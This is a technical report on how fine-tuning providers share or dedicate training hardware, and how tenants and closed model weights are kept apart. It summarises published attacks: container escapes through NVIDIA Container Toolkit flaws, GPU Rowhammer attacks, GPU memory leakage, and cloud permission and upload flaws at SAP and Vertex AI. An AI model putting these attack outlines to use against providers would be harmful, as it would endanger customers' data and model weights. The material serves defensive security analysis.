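Fireworks AI sells a similar service, Serverless Training, which it describes as a "shared pooled trainer". Customers also share the samplers. The service supports only LoRA, and its price list has ten open-weight base models, from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Each account can have eight active runs by default.

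Fireworks also offers managed fine-tuning, where the customer uploads data and Fireworks runs the training loop. On some models in the pool, these managed jobs count toward the same limit as the customer's own runs. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that both kinds run on the same machines. If so, a customer who only uploads a file may share a trainer with customers whose own programs send it requests.

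Weights & Biases (W&B) runs a shared service for reinforcement learning. According to W&B's *Serverless RL*, the service trains LoRA adapters by running many users' jobs on the same infrastructure, which can grow to dozens of GPUs. The machines are in CoreWeave's cloud, so customers have to trust both CoreWeave's hardware and W&B's software. W&B stores the adapters in the customer's account and automatically deploys every checkpoint for inference, so even an unfinished adapter reaches the serving machines as soon as the job saves it.

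### Why pooling is cheaper

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the frozen base takes 140 GB in bf16, and a rank-16 adapter's complete training state takes 3.3 GB. The table compares the memory needed for three ways to run jobs for twenty customers, before counting activations, and shows how much a pool can save.

| Twenty jobs on a 70-billion-parameter model | Copies of the base model | Memory | 80 GB GPUs needed |
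|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rank-16 LoRA | 1 | 206 GB | 3 |
| Separate rank-16 LoRA jobs | 20 | 2,870 GB | 40 |
| Separate full fine-tuning jobs | 20, all changing | 22,400 GB | 280 |

The pool's three GPUs would be far slower than forty if all twenty customers sent data constantly, but customers usually leave gaps. Thinking Machines says pooling keeps its machines busy even when users train with small batches or have delays in their programs. Reinforcement learning leaves especially long gaps. Suppose each step takes five seconds on the trainer, followed by 45 seconds in which the samplers write answers and the customer's program scores them. A dedicated trainer would then sit idle 90 percent of the time, and a pool could serve ten such customers with the same GPUs.

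W&B says that sharing reduces training costs "significantly", and Moritz and Griggs write that one base model can serve thousands of users, but neither source gives measurements. Fireworks' prices give a better idea of what sharing makes possible. A customer who trains three times on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 15 million training tokens. At Fireworks' listed rates, this costs about $32 on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model and $375 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Just holding an earlier Kimi model, the trillion-parameter K2, in bf16 takes eleven GPUs with 192 GB each, which few customers would rent for one small adapter.

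Full fine-tuning can't share a base model in this way. After the first step, each customer has different weights, so the GPUs can't combine the customers' multiplications. A provider could still let two full jobs take turns on the same GPUs, but at every switch it would have to move 840 GB of master weights and moments out and another 840 GB in. For the rank-16 adapter, the same data take up 2.5 GB, so a provider can keep many customers' state in memory at once.

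### Dedicated trainers

Fireworks' Dedicated Training is for customers who need full-parameter training, a base model outside the shared pool, or more control over checkpoints and deployments. It also supports LoRA. Customers pick a training shape, which is a preset configuration for a particular model, and Fireworks sets up a trainer for the run. If the job has to generate text, the customer also creates an inference deployment. Fireworks bills for the trainer and the deployment separately, and the customer has to delete both when the work is done.

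Fireworks doesn't say whether a dedicated trainer occupies whole servers. A LoRA job on an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, and a server usually has eight, so the other seven could be running other customers' jobs. Fireworks counts dedicated trainers against the account's GPU quota, which suggests it allocates capacity by GPU rather than by server. A customer could therefore have a trainer to itself and still share the host machine, its network cards and its operating system.

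Amazon allocates whole servers for its closed Nova models, at least when customers tune them on HyperPod clusters or in SageMaker training jobs. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*, every job for the first generation of Nova uses ml.p5.48xlarge instances. Each instance has eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory apiece.

| Nova 1 model | Nodes, LoRA | Nodes, full fine-tuning | GPUs | GPU memory | Sequence length, LoRA | Sequence length, full |
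|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.28 TB | 65,536 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Lite | 4 | 4 | 32 | 2.56 TB | 32,768 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Pro | 6 | 6 | 48 | 3.84 TB | 65,536 tokens | 65,536 tokens |

The identical node counts are surprising, because LoRA needs far less memory for the parameters it trains. One likely reason is the length of the examples. At the 14 MB per token estimated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, the activations for one example of 65,536 tokens would take about 940 GB unless the job recomputed some of them. That is more memory than a whole node has, and LoRA doesn't reduce it. AWS may also be choosing node counts for speed, or using configurations it has tested. Memory alone can't explain why, for continued pre-training, in which the model learns from raw text, AWS lists 16 nodes for Lite but only 12 for Pro, the larger model.

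Evaluation jobs run on a single node, which suggests that one node can hold a Nova 1 model that isn't training. If this includes Pro, a LoRA job spreads the frozen weights over six servers even though one could hold them. All six servers and the network between them then need protection, instead of just one machine.

Amazon hasn't published the models' sizes, but the node counts also give a rough ceiling on them. At 16 bytes per parameter, Micro's two nodes could fully fine-tune at most 80 billion parameters, and Pro's six nodes at most 240 billion. The real sizes could be well below this, because activations also need room. They could be higher only if AWS uses one of the methods that need fewer than 16 bytes per parameter.

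HyperPod is one of three places to tune Nova. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* compares it with Bedrock, which hides all the infrastructure, and SageMaker training jobs, for which AWS creates and removes the machines. SageMaker supports LoRA and full fine-tuning.

AWS has since made a fourth option, "serverless compute", the default in its Python software for SageMaker. According to AWS's *AI Model Customization Job Submission*, training jobs now run this way unless the customer asks for dedicated instances. One feature, which mixes the customer's examples with Amazon's own datasets for Nova, works only on serverless compute, so serverless jobs involve Nova's secret weights as well as open ones.

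AWS doesn't say there what hardware serverless jobs run on, or whether they share it. The name doesn't settle this either, because Fireworks and W&B use "serverless" for services they describe as shared, while AWS uses it for infrastructure that customers don't have to choose or manage. A service that started a fresh server for each job would still fit AWS's use of the term.

### What Google and Amazon disclose about closed models

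Google has described its arrangement in the most detail, though the account is old. Its *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) explains how the Vertex AI platform tuned adapters as of July 2023. For each customer project, Vertex AI created a separate "tenant project" and ran the training on virtual machines inside it. Those machines loaded the frozen base weights and the customer's examples, trained the adapter, and saved checkpoints to a storage bucket reserved for that customer. Google deleted temporary checkpoints within 30 days. Its staff needed a business reason to enter the project, such as debugging a failed job, and Google logged every access request.

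For serving, Google ran a shared service that kept the frozen model in memory, received the customer's adapter with each request, and applied it for that request only. Customers therefore shared one copy of the base model during serving but not during training. Virtual machines belonging to different customers can still run on one physical server, and Google doesn't say whether the ones used for training did.

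In its current documentation, Google Cloud is less specific about the machines and doesn't say whether training jobs still get separate virtual machines. It offers tuning for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, with adapter sizes from 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1 to 8 for the larger 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud says it stores the prepared dataset and the tuned model in the region the customer chose, but may move the computation to other US or EU regions that have free accelerators, without the customer seeing it. The frozen Gemini weights must be present wherever the job runs, so moving jobs puts copies in more locations.

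An Amazon Bedrock tuning job spans three AWS accounts, according to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of a talk at an AWS security conference. Software in Bedrock's service account starts a SageMaker training job in the model deployment account. That job reads the examples from the customer's account through a private network interface, with read-only access, and saves the tuned model to a bucket in the deployment account. AWS's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock* describes the same route and adds that a key supplied by the customer encrypts the tuned model.

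AWS has said that Bedrock keeps one deployment account for each model developer. This separates Anthropic's models from Meta's, but it doesn't by itself separate two customers who are both tuning an Anthropic model. Google gave each customer its own tenant project. AWS describes no per-customer account for training, and it doesn't say whether two jobs in the same deployment account can run on one server.

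The difference is clearer once the model is in use. Bedrock's ordinary capacity is shared by all customers, while its provisioned capacity serves only one. In AWS's walkthrough, the customer buys provisioned capacity before using a tuned Llama model, so the private copy that AWS makes of the model runs on capacity reserved for that customer.

Customers fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock. When AWS made tuning of Claude 3 Haiku generally available in November 2024, its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model at the time. In July 2026 it was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and only in one AWS region. Anthropic's exposure through Bedrock tuning is small,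 whether or not customers' jobs share machines, because none of its newer models are on the list.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and Microsoft's service

OpenAI's customers choose a base model and a training method but not the hardware, so they can't tell from the job itself whether another customer's work is running on the same machines. This will soon be a mostly historical question, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. The table is based on the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

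| Date | Organizations that can no longer start jobs |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Those that had never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI shut down the tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on October 23, 2026. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the mini versions of both will leave OpenAI's API on January 14, 2027. A customer who tunes one of them just before the January 6 deadline can use the result for about a week.

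Even so, OpenAI's weights remain on machines that run customer jobs, because Microsoft sells tuning of the same models through its Foundry service. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* covers GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with their smaller versions, o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5. Microsoft also tunes four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. When it announced extended support for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Microsoft said that it would be the only company tuning them from April 2026 and that tuned GPT-4o deployments would end on March 31, 2027.

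Microsoft says that it uses LoRA and offers three tiers of training.

| Tier | Where the job runs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The region of the customer's resource | Microsoft guarantees that data stay in the region |
| Global | Wherever Microsoft has capacity | Cheaper; Microsoft copies data and weights to the training region |
| Developer (preview) | Idle capacity | Cheapest; Microsoft may interrupt the job and resume it later, and doesn't guarantee where data stay |

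Microsoft employee davevoutila (2025) warned in *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* that, under the new global tier, training data and the resulting weights might be copied to another region. On launch day, the service opened to customers in twelve more regions, such as Brazil South and Japan East, while standard training remained limited to three. With LoRA, the resulting weights could be just a small adapter. But the machines also need the frozen GPT model, so OpenAI's secret weights must be in every region where Microsoft runs this training.

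On the developer tier, customers may use the same GPUs one after another. If Microsoft interrupts a job and gives its GPUs to a different customer, it has to save the first job's adapter and optimizer state and clear them from GPU memory before the second job starts. Standard jobs may also queue behind other customers' work, so their machines probably pass from customer to customer too.

Microsoft promises that other customers and OpenAI can't see a customer's training data, and that only the customer can use the tuned model. It hosts the models in its own cloud, separate from OpenAI's services. It doesn't say whether tuning jobs from several customers run together on one machine or share one frozen GPT model in memory.

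### Does LoRA go with sharing?

The table sets out the arrangements that these providers describe. "Not stated" means that the provider doesn't address the point in the source named.

| Service | Base models | Method | Shared or dedicated | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Open-weight | LoRA | Shared pool | Thinking Machines, undated |
| Fireworks Serverless | Open-weight | LoRA | Shared pool | Fireworks, 2026 |
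| W&B Serverless RL | Not stated | LoRA | Shared | W&B, undated |
| SkyRL tx, on the operator's own hardware | One per engine | LoRA | Shared pool | Moritz and Griggs, 2025 |
| Fireworks Dedicated | Open-weight | LoRA or full | Dedicated trainer; whole servers not stated | Fireworks, 2026 |
| Nova 1 on HyperPod | Closed | LoRA or full | Whole servers | AWS, undated |
| SageMaker serverless | Nova (closed) and others | Several | Not stated | AWS, undated |
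| Bedrock | Closed, and open-weight Llama | Not stated | Not stated | AWS, 2025 |
| Vertex AI in 2023 | Closed | Adapters | Separate virtual machines per customer project | Google, 2023 |
| Gemini tuning | Closed | Adapters | Not stated | Google Cloud, 2025 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Closed GPT models and four open-weight models | LoRA | Not stated | Microsoft, undated |

All four shared services train only LoRA adapters, as expected, since customers can share a base model only if nobody changes it. Both companies that describe where they run full fine-tuning use dedicated trainers for it. But a LoRA job doesn't necessarily share a machine. Fireworks runs LoRA jobs on dedicated trainers for customers who want them, AWS gives a Nova LoRA job as many servers as a full fine-tuning job, and Google trained adapters on separate virtual machines.

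The evidence that pools hold mostly open-weight models is weaker. The claim holds for Tinker and Fireworks, the two services that both document a pool and name their base models. But these companies sell access to public models and have good commercial reasons to advertise sharing. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would save just as much by pooling adapters on closed models, and have less reason to say so. Microsoft offers LoRA, cheaper tiers and interruptible jobs, which together would suit a pool or a queue of separate jobs equally well.

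A closed model would also be easier to pool in one respect, because a provider that takes only files gives a hostile customer fewer ways to interfere with a shared trainer. The basic OpenAI and Microsoft services take only a file, while Tinker and Fireworks accept requests from the customer's own program, and Fireworks also accepts gradients from it.

Giving each customer separate machines creates more copies of a closed model's weights than running jobs in shared pools. If a hundred customers tune adapters at the same time on separate machines, a hundred sets of machines hold the complete base model. A few pools could do the same work with a few copies, and RAND counts extra copies as a route for attack. But a thief who got into one of those pools would reach the adapters and training examples of dozens of customers as well as the base model. With open-weight models, the number of copies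 doesn't matter, and a dedicated trainer is safer for the customer as long as the rest of the server isn't running other customers' jobs.

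## How tenants are kept apart on training machines, and where that has failed

A provider can separate two customers' jobs with one or more kinds of barrier. The table lists the barriers roughly from weakest to strongest, except that network partitions come last because they can only add to the others.

| Barrier | What enforces it | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside a pooled trainer | The provider's training program | Other tenants' examples, adapters and optimizer state, and the base model |
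| Containers on a shared server | The server's Linux kernel | Everything on the server, including its credentials |
| Shared or partitioned GPUs | The GPU and its driver | Data that other customers keep on the same GPU |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor | The same as a container breach |
| Whole servers, cleared between customers | The scheduler and the cleaning procedure | Whatever the last customer left behind |
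| Network partitions | Switches and network cards | Weights and gradients in transit, shared storage, other servers |

How strong the barriers between tenants must be depends on what customers can run. Tinker and Fireworks' shared pool accept only requests from customers' programs, while other services run training code or whole containers that customers supply. Every attack described below requires running the attacker's code on the provider's machines.

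### Software inside a pooled trainer

In a pooled trainer, only the program's record of which customer each example belongs to keeps tenants apart, because the hardware does not separate them. In the earlier example of twenty rank-16 jobs, one program can access all 140 GB of frozen base weights and 66 GB of customers' training state on the three GPUs.

An error in that record could mix up customers' training data or give a customer someone else's checkpoint. Servers that apply many adapters to one base model face the same risk, but a mix-up there affects one answer, whereas one during training permanently changes the adapter. If a flaw let a customer run code inside the training program, that customer could reach everything the program holds.

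Data can also leak through reused GPU memory, which software often doesn't clear because overwriting it takes time. When one run leaves the pool and another takes its place, the new run's memory may still contain the old run's numbers. This does no harm unless a bug makes the program read the memory before writing to it.

None of the incidents and experiments covered here involved tenants who share one base model in training, so these risks are inferred from how pools work. The closest experiments involve separate programs on one GPU. A provider could test its own pool fairly easily. If a customer sends nothing, their adapter should stay bit-for-bit identical while the pool works for others. A customer's gradients should be the same, apart from rounding, whether or not the batch includes other customers' examples.

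### Containers on a shared server

A container packages a program with the files it needs. The program runs as an ordinary process, and the Linux kernel restricts which files, processes and network connections it can see. All containers on a server normally share one kernel. Containers that use a GPU usually also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects them to the GPU driver. The toolkit does part of its work with the server's own privileges, before the container's restrictions are all in force.

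Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the NVIDIA Container Toolkit after noticing that AI services such as Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP tend to run models and training jobs as containers on shared machines, with several customers using the same GPU. In 2024 it found a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that let anyone who could choose the container image (the packaged files a container starts from) take control of the whole server. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists data theft and tampering among the possible results.

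According to Wiz, the flaw exposed an entire cluster shared by several tenants at some cloud providers. It also affected gVisor, a stricter container sandbox from Google, though the last step in taking full control of the server might not have worked without changes on some Linux systems.

A second flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, had much the same effect in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a hostile container could gain full control of the server and then reach the models and data of every other customer on it. Wiz had recently used similar flaws to reach customer data at two AI services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz advises providers to add at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtual machines.

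An intruder on a serving machine gets the weights in use and the requests passing through. A training machine also exposes customers' training examples, optimizer state, checkpoints, and credentials that can write to checkpoint storage.

Giving each customer whole servers would have confined both flaws to the attacker's own machines, as long as the credentials on those machines gave access to nothing else. It would not have protected a closed base model, because escaping from a container on a server that holds secret weights puts them within reach even when no other customer is there. Services that accept only data files, such as the basic OpenAI and Microsoft ones, close off this route for customers, though a container image an attacker altered at its source could still introduce the flaw.

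### Sharing and partitioning a GPU

Customers can share a GPU in three ways. With time-slicing, their programs take turns, and each program's data can stay in memory while the others run. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits a server GPU into instances, each with its own part of the memory. MIG is of little use for large training jobs, since even the LoRA job on a 70-billion-parameter model needs two whole GPUs.

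With time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service, page tables keep programs apart. A page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory. The driver sets up these tables, but they are in the same GPU memory as customers' data.

Rowhammer attacks can corrupt that memory without exploiting a software bug. Memory chips hold each bit as an electrical charge, and rapidly rereading one row of cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some bits flip. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have known about this effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and a University of Toronto group has demonstrated it on NVIDIA graphics cards.

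In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. A single flip in a 16-bit weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to under 0.1 percent. None of the flips they found could do this to 32-bit weights, but they expected a longer search to find some that could.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) aimed the flips at page tables instead. This gave an ordinary user's program access to all the memory on the GPU, including another program's language-model weights. The program then used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the host, despite the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which host memory a GPU can touch.

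Both attacks relied on error-correcting code (ECC) being switched off. ECC repairs single flipped bits, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. It slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 percent in the *GPUHammer* tests, and two cloud providers left it off by default on these cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced so many flips that some fell close enough together for ECC to fail.

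| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | ECC during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Off | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Off | Read and changed all GPU memory; took control of the host |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488, measured with ECC off | On | Crashed the GPU about once an hour; gained elevated privileges |

Crashes would hurt a training job more than a serving one. If a serving machine crashes, the provider can send users' requests to another server, but losing one GPU stops a training job spread over sixteen, and the job loses all progress since its last resumable checkpoint. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes per crash.

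The Toronto group tested tampering only on models that were answering requests, so the effects on training described here are inferred from how training jobs work. In full fine-tuning, a flipped bit in the working weights could badly distort one step's gradients, but it lasts only until the next step replaces those weights. A flip in the master weights carries over into later steps and checkpoints. In a LoRA job, nothing rewrites the frozen base model, so the damage remains until the job reloads it, and if tenants share the base model, it would affect all of them. A hash check on the base model would catch this only if the provider ran it on the copy in GPU memory, not just on the stored file.

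The danger is less certain for the machines that train large models. All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips in its tests of the A100, a server GPU that uses a different type of memory called HBM. The A100's successor, the H100, also uses HBM. These memory chips correct single-bit errors internally, which may hide some flips. NVIDIA's security notice still covers several GPU generations, including Hopper, the H100's generation, and the newer Blackwell.

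The evidence on MIG is mixed. *GPUHammer* argues that MIG blocks tampering between tenants because their data never share a memory bank. *GPUBreach* lists the effect of its attack under MIG as unknown. These positions are compatible because the *GPUBreach* attack corrupts the attacker's own page tables, which might lie within the attacker's partition. Lin and colleagues cite research on side channels that leaked information about other users' models, and on covert channels, which let two cooperating programs pass data. One of the covert-channel papers challenges MIG's isolation guarantees.

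In August 2026, OSG, which connects computing sites for research, told those sites to prioritize shared GPU systems and GDDR6 cards, and to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on (OSG, 2026). Both settings still make attacks harder, even though *GPUThor* got past ECC and *GPUBreach* got past the IOMMU. A provider that lets customers run GPU programs gets more protection by giving each customer a whole server, because an attacker who takes over the host then finds nobody else's data there. Tinker's customers can't run GPU programs on its pool, which is how these attacks start.

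### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from others on the same server. A customer who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine is still confined to that virtual machine. Google described this kind of arrangement for Vertex AI in 2023.

If the provider attaches whole GPUs to a virtual machine, the GPU driver runs inside that machine. The attack in *GPUBreach* gets from the GPU to the host through the driver, so here the attacker would probably control the virtual machine but not the server beneath it. Lin and colleagues worked on GPUs connected directly to the host and didn't test this.

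None of the incidents described here involved an escape from a virtual machine, but a handful of cases is weak evidence of how often escapes happen. If a customer's code runs in the same virtual machine as the trainer, the hypervisor protects other customers but not the base model. To protect the weights of a closed model, the provider would have to run the customer's code and the trainer in separate virtual machines that exchange only requests and results.

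### Whole servers and what has to be cleared

When each customer gets whole servers, the provider relies on its scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) and on cleaning the servers between jobs to keep customers apart. Without that cleaning, the next customer could find data the last one left behind. The table shows what full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model can leave on its two servers.

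| Place | What the job can leave there | How the provider can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1,120 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state, plus activations | Overwrite it before the next job starts |
| Host memory | Up to 840 GB of offloaded master weights and moments; training examples | Overwrite it, or switch the server off and on |
| Local disks | The base model (140 GB), checkpoints waiting for upload (up to 840 GB each), the dataset and logs | Encrypt them with a separate key for each job and destroy the key afterwards |

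A LoRA job leaves behind the whole base model, though its adapter state is only about 2.5 GB. Serving machines are easier to manage because they can keep the base model loaded for the next customer and clear only the requests and adapters.

A separate program should clear the machine and confirm that it has finished before the scheduler assigns the next job. The job can't be relied on to do this itself, because it never reaches its last lines of code if it crashes or if the provider interrupts it, as Microsoft may do on its cheapest tier. If a customer may have gained full control of the server, the provider also needs to check the firmware (the built-in software of components such as network cards), because it survives a disk wipe.

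*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows that some GPUs did not clear local memory, a small and fast region of GPU memory, so one program could read data that another had left there. On one AMD card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Data also leaked between containers.

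The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. According to SecurityWeek, products from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel did not appear to be affected. Apple and Qualcomm began releasing patches, while AMD planned optional protections for March 2024, which it said would be off by default. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported the researchers' view that machine learning in data centers might also be affected.

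Data left in GPU memory by a training job would come from the forward and backward passes and could include intermediate results computed from customers' examples. The demonstrated attack needs two programs on the same GPU, so giving each customer whole servers would prevent it if the provider clears the GPUs between customers. Training services that use NVIDIA GPUs apparently didn't have this flaw, but they still have to clear the GPUs' much larger main memory.

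### Network partitions, shared storage and control systems

A network partition limits which machines can exchange data. For a job on two servers, it could allow traffic between those servers and to the job's own storage, and block everything else. Partitions matter more for training than for serving, because the complete weights cross the network at every step and samplers may open their memory to direct writes. The switches should enforce the limit where possible, since an attacker who controls a server can change any rules the server applies.

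Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how weak internal boundaries exposed almost everything in SAP AI Core, a service that lets companies train and run models in SAP's cloud. Wiz signed up as a customer and started a normal training job in a container with very limited network access. The software that restricted the container's traffic ran next to the job, and Wiz got past it. Wiz could then reach the internal network, where several systems gave access to any machine that could connect to them.

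Wiz could open shared storage that held other customers' code and training datasets, sorted by customer number. It could also change the container images that SAP used to run its services. It gained administrator rights over the cluster and access to credentials for customers' accounts at other cloud providers.

Separate servers for each customer wouldn't have prevented this, because customers would still have shared the storage, the internal network and the control software. The attack could also have started from a serving job, since running an uploaded model can run code that comes with it. Training made the exposure worse because SAP's service kept customers' datasets and the credentials for fetching more data.

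*ModeLeak* reports two flaws that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in Google's Vertex AI in 2024. The first was that Vertex AI ran each custom training job under an account that could read and change all the storage in the customer's project, so an employee with permission only to create jobs could reach far more data than the job needed. A training job has to read its examples and write its result, but it doesn't need access to other datasets or permission to delete storage.

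The second flaw, in serving, let a malicious model deployed by a customer copy the other models deployed from the same project, including LoRA adapters that Google's interface didn't allow customers to export. Unit 42 warns that thieves could use the adapters to reproduce a company's tuning, but this seems overstated for adapters on closed Google models, since Unit 42 doesn't report reaching the base weights. The concern is stronger for the complete models Unit 42 copied. In both cases, Unit 42 demonstrated access only within a single customer's project.

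Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes an attack that did cross from one customer to another. In early 2026, an outsider with their own Google Cloud account could replace a model while another customer was uploading it to Vertex AI. Google's software for customers didn't check who owned the storage it was uploading to. The flaw affected customers who hadn't chosen a storage location and whose default location didn't exist yet. Once the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on Google's serving machines and could read model files from the victim's other deployments there.

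The replacement could run code because it was a pickle file. A replaced starting checkpoint could do more damage on a training host than on a serving host, since its code would run on the same machine as the customer's examples and under an account that can write new models. Giving each customer a whole server wouldn't have helped in either case, because the attacker's file arrived through the normal upload process.

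Unit 42 used a language model to search Google's code, and says this kind of analysis once took days and is now much faster. Outsiders will probably find flaws in providers' upload tools and control software more often.

The table gives the dates for each case and an assessment of whether separate servers would have protected other customers. A "yes" doesn't mean a closed base model on the attacker's own server would have been safe.

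| Case | Reported | Fixed | Would whole servers have protected other customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals (Trail of Bits) | Public in January 2024 | Varies by manufacturer | Yes, with clearing between jobs |
| SAP AI Core (Wiz) | January 25, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | No |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 (Wiz) | September 1, 2024 | September 26, 2024; completed in version 1.17.4 | Only if the server's credentials opened nothing else |
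| Vertex AI, 2024 (Unit 42) | Not stated | Yes, date not stated | No: the weakness was in account permissions |
| *GPUHammer* | January 15, 2025 | NVIDIA advised turning on ECC | Yes |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 (Wiz) | May 17, 2025 | July 15, 2025 | Only if the server's credentials opened nothing else |
| *GPUBreach* | November 11, 2025 | Not stated | Yes, under the same condition |
| Vertex AI, 2026 (Unit 42) | March 5, 2026 | March 31 and April 15, 2026 | No |
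| *GPUThor* | April 29, 2026 | NVIDIA planned a notice for August 25, 2026 | Yes, under the same condition |

Wiz says no customer data was compromised in the SAP case. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, attackers weren't actively exploiting *GPUHammer* when it became public. Wiz and Unit 42 don't say whether anyone misused the Container Toolkit or Vertex AI flaws before they were fixed.

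Two of the first fixes were incomplete. Wiz bypassed SAP's first patch within twelve days using two new flaws, and SAP didn't fix all the flaws until May. NVIDIA's first patch for CVE-2024-0132 could also be bypassed, and the bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-23359. A provider that promptly installed NVIDIA's September patch was therefore still exposed until version 1.17.4, unless it had a second barrier behind the container.

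## Protecting weights while a job is training

Separate servers protect customers from one another, but they don't protect a closed base model from the customer whose job is running, the staff who maintain the servers, or a malicious library inside the training program. Amazon lets customers train its closed Nova models on clusters the customers set up themselves, and it protects the weights from those customers by controlling the servers' software and holding every checkpoint. Confidential computing protects weights from the staff, and from a cloud company that hosts another company's model, by encrypting data that leaves the processors. If these protections fail, limits on outgoing traffic can slow a theft, and signed checkpoints can expose tampering.

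### Restricted instance groups

A customer who creates a HyperPod cluster normally controls everything on it. To train Nova there, the customer has to add a restricted instance group, a set of servers whose software AWS controls. The customer can choose the type and number of servers, their storage, their private network and the account role that sets their permissions. The settings don't include the startup script that customers supply for ordinary HyperPod groups to run their own commands on each server.

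According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod Essential Commands Guide*, the customer starts a job by submitting a recipe, which is a file of training settings, with the name of one of Amazon's Nova container images. The customer can then watch the job, cancel it or run an evaluation. The servers seem to accept only approved images. AWS's *Troubleshooting the Amazon SageMaker HyperPod observability add-on* says that even AWS's own monitoring software may fail to start if its images aren't yet on the approved list.

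The table adds details from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (2026) and AWS's *Cluster and task observability*.

| Customer's action on a restricted group | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Choose servers, storage and private network | Yes |
| Change training settings; start and cancel jobs | Yes |
| Read logs through CloudWatch, AWS's logging service | Yes |
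| Monitor GPU use, traffic between GPUs and storage use | Yes, since March 2026 |
| Read a container's output directly with `kubectl logs` | No |
| Connect from the cluster's ordinary servers | No, the network blocks it |
| Give each program its own account role | No, monitoring uses the group's role |
| Log in to a server | Unclear |

Login access matters more than anything else in the table, because a customer with administrator rights on a server could copy the weights from memory. AWS's *Accessing SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* explains how customers open a session on a HyperPod server through AWS Systems Manager, but AWS doesn't make clear whether this works on restricted servers. For security reasons, AWS has ruled out both logging in to the machines it creates for SageMaker training jobs and using warm pools for these jobs. A warm pool keeps a server running after a job ends so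 that the next one starts faster, which could leave Nova weights on an idle machine.

Programs in a restricted HyperPod group share one account role, so an intruder who got into the monitoring software would have the whole group's permissions, which may include reading the customer's training data. Ordinary HyperPod groups can give each program only the permissions it needs.

### Checkpoints that customers can use but not keep

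When a SageMaker training job on Nova ends, the customer gets a small file containing the checkpoint's address. AWS's *Iterative Training* explains that the checkpoint itself stays in an "escrow" bucket in an AWS-managed account because the Nova weights are proprietary. The customer can use the address for evaluation, deployment or another training job. HyperPod jobs also save to an AWS-managed bucket, where customers can't use their own encryption keys.

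This stops customers from copying the checkpoint into their own accounts in the normal way. AWS also says that only the customer's account can access the escrow bucket, using its own permissions. It's unclear from that wording whether a customer could read the files directly.

AWS keeps these checkpoints until the customer deletes them. It suggests planning for three to five rounds of training, each starting from the previous checkpoint. After full fine-tuning, every round leaves a complete set of weights that differs only slightly from Nova's, so a hundred customers running five rounds each would leave 500 near-copies. Customers therefore decide how many near-copies of Amazon's secret weights exist, and their main reason to delete any is to save on storage costs.

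AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* are a newer, stricter arrangement. Customers get an identifier for the model but never see a storage address, and AWS does not let them download, export or view the files. Only AWS's platform can create these packages, and so far they come only from one type of serverless job, reinforcement learning over several turns of conversation. Customers can evaluate the packaged model, and AWS planned to let them start new training jobs from it in the third quarter of 2026.

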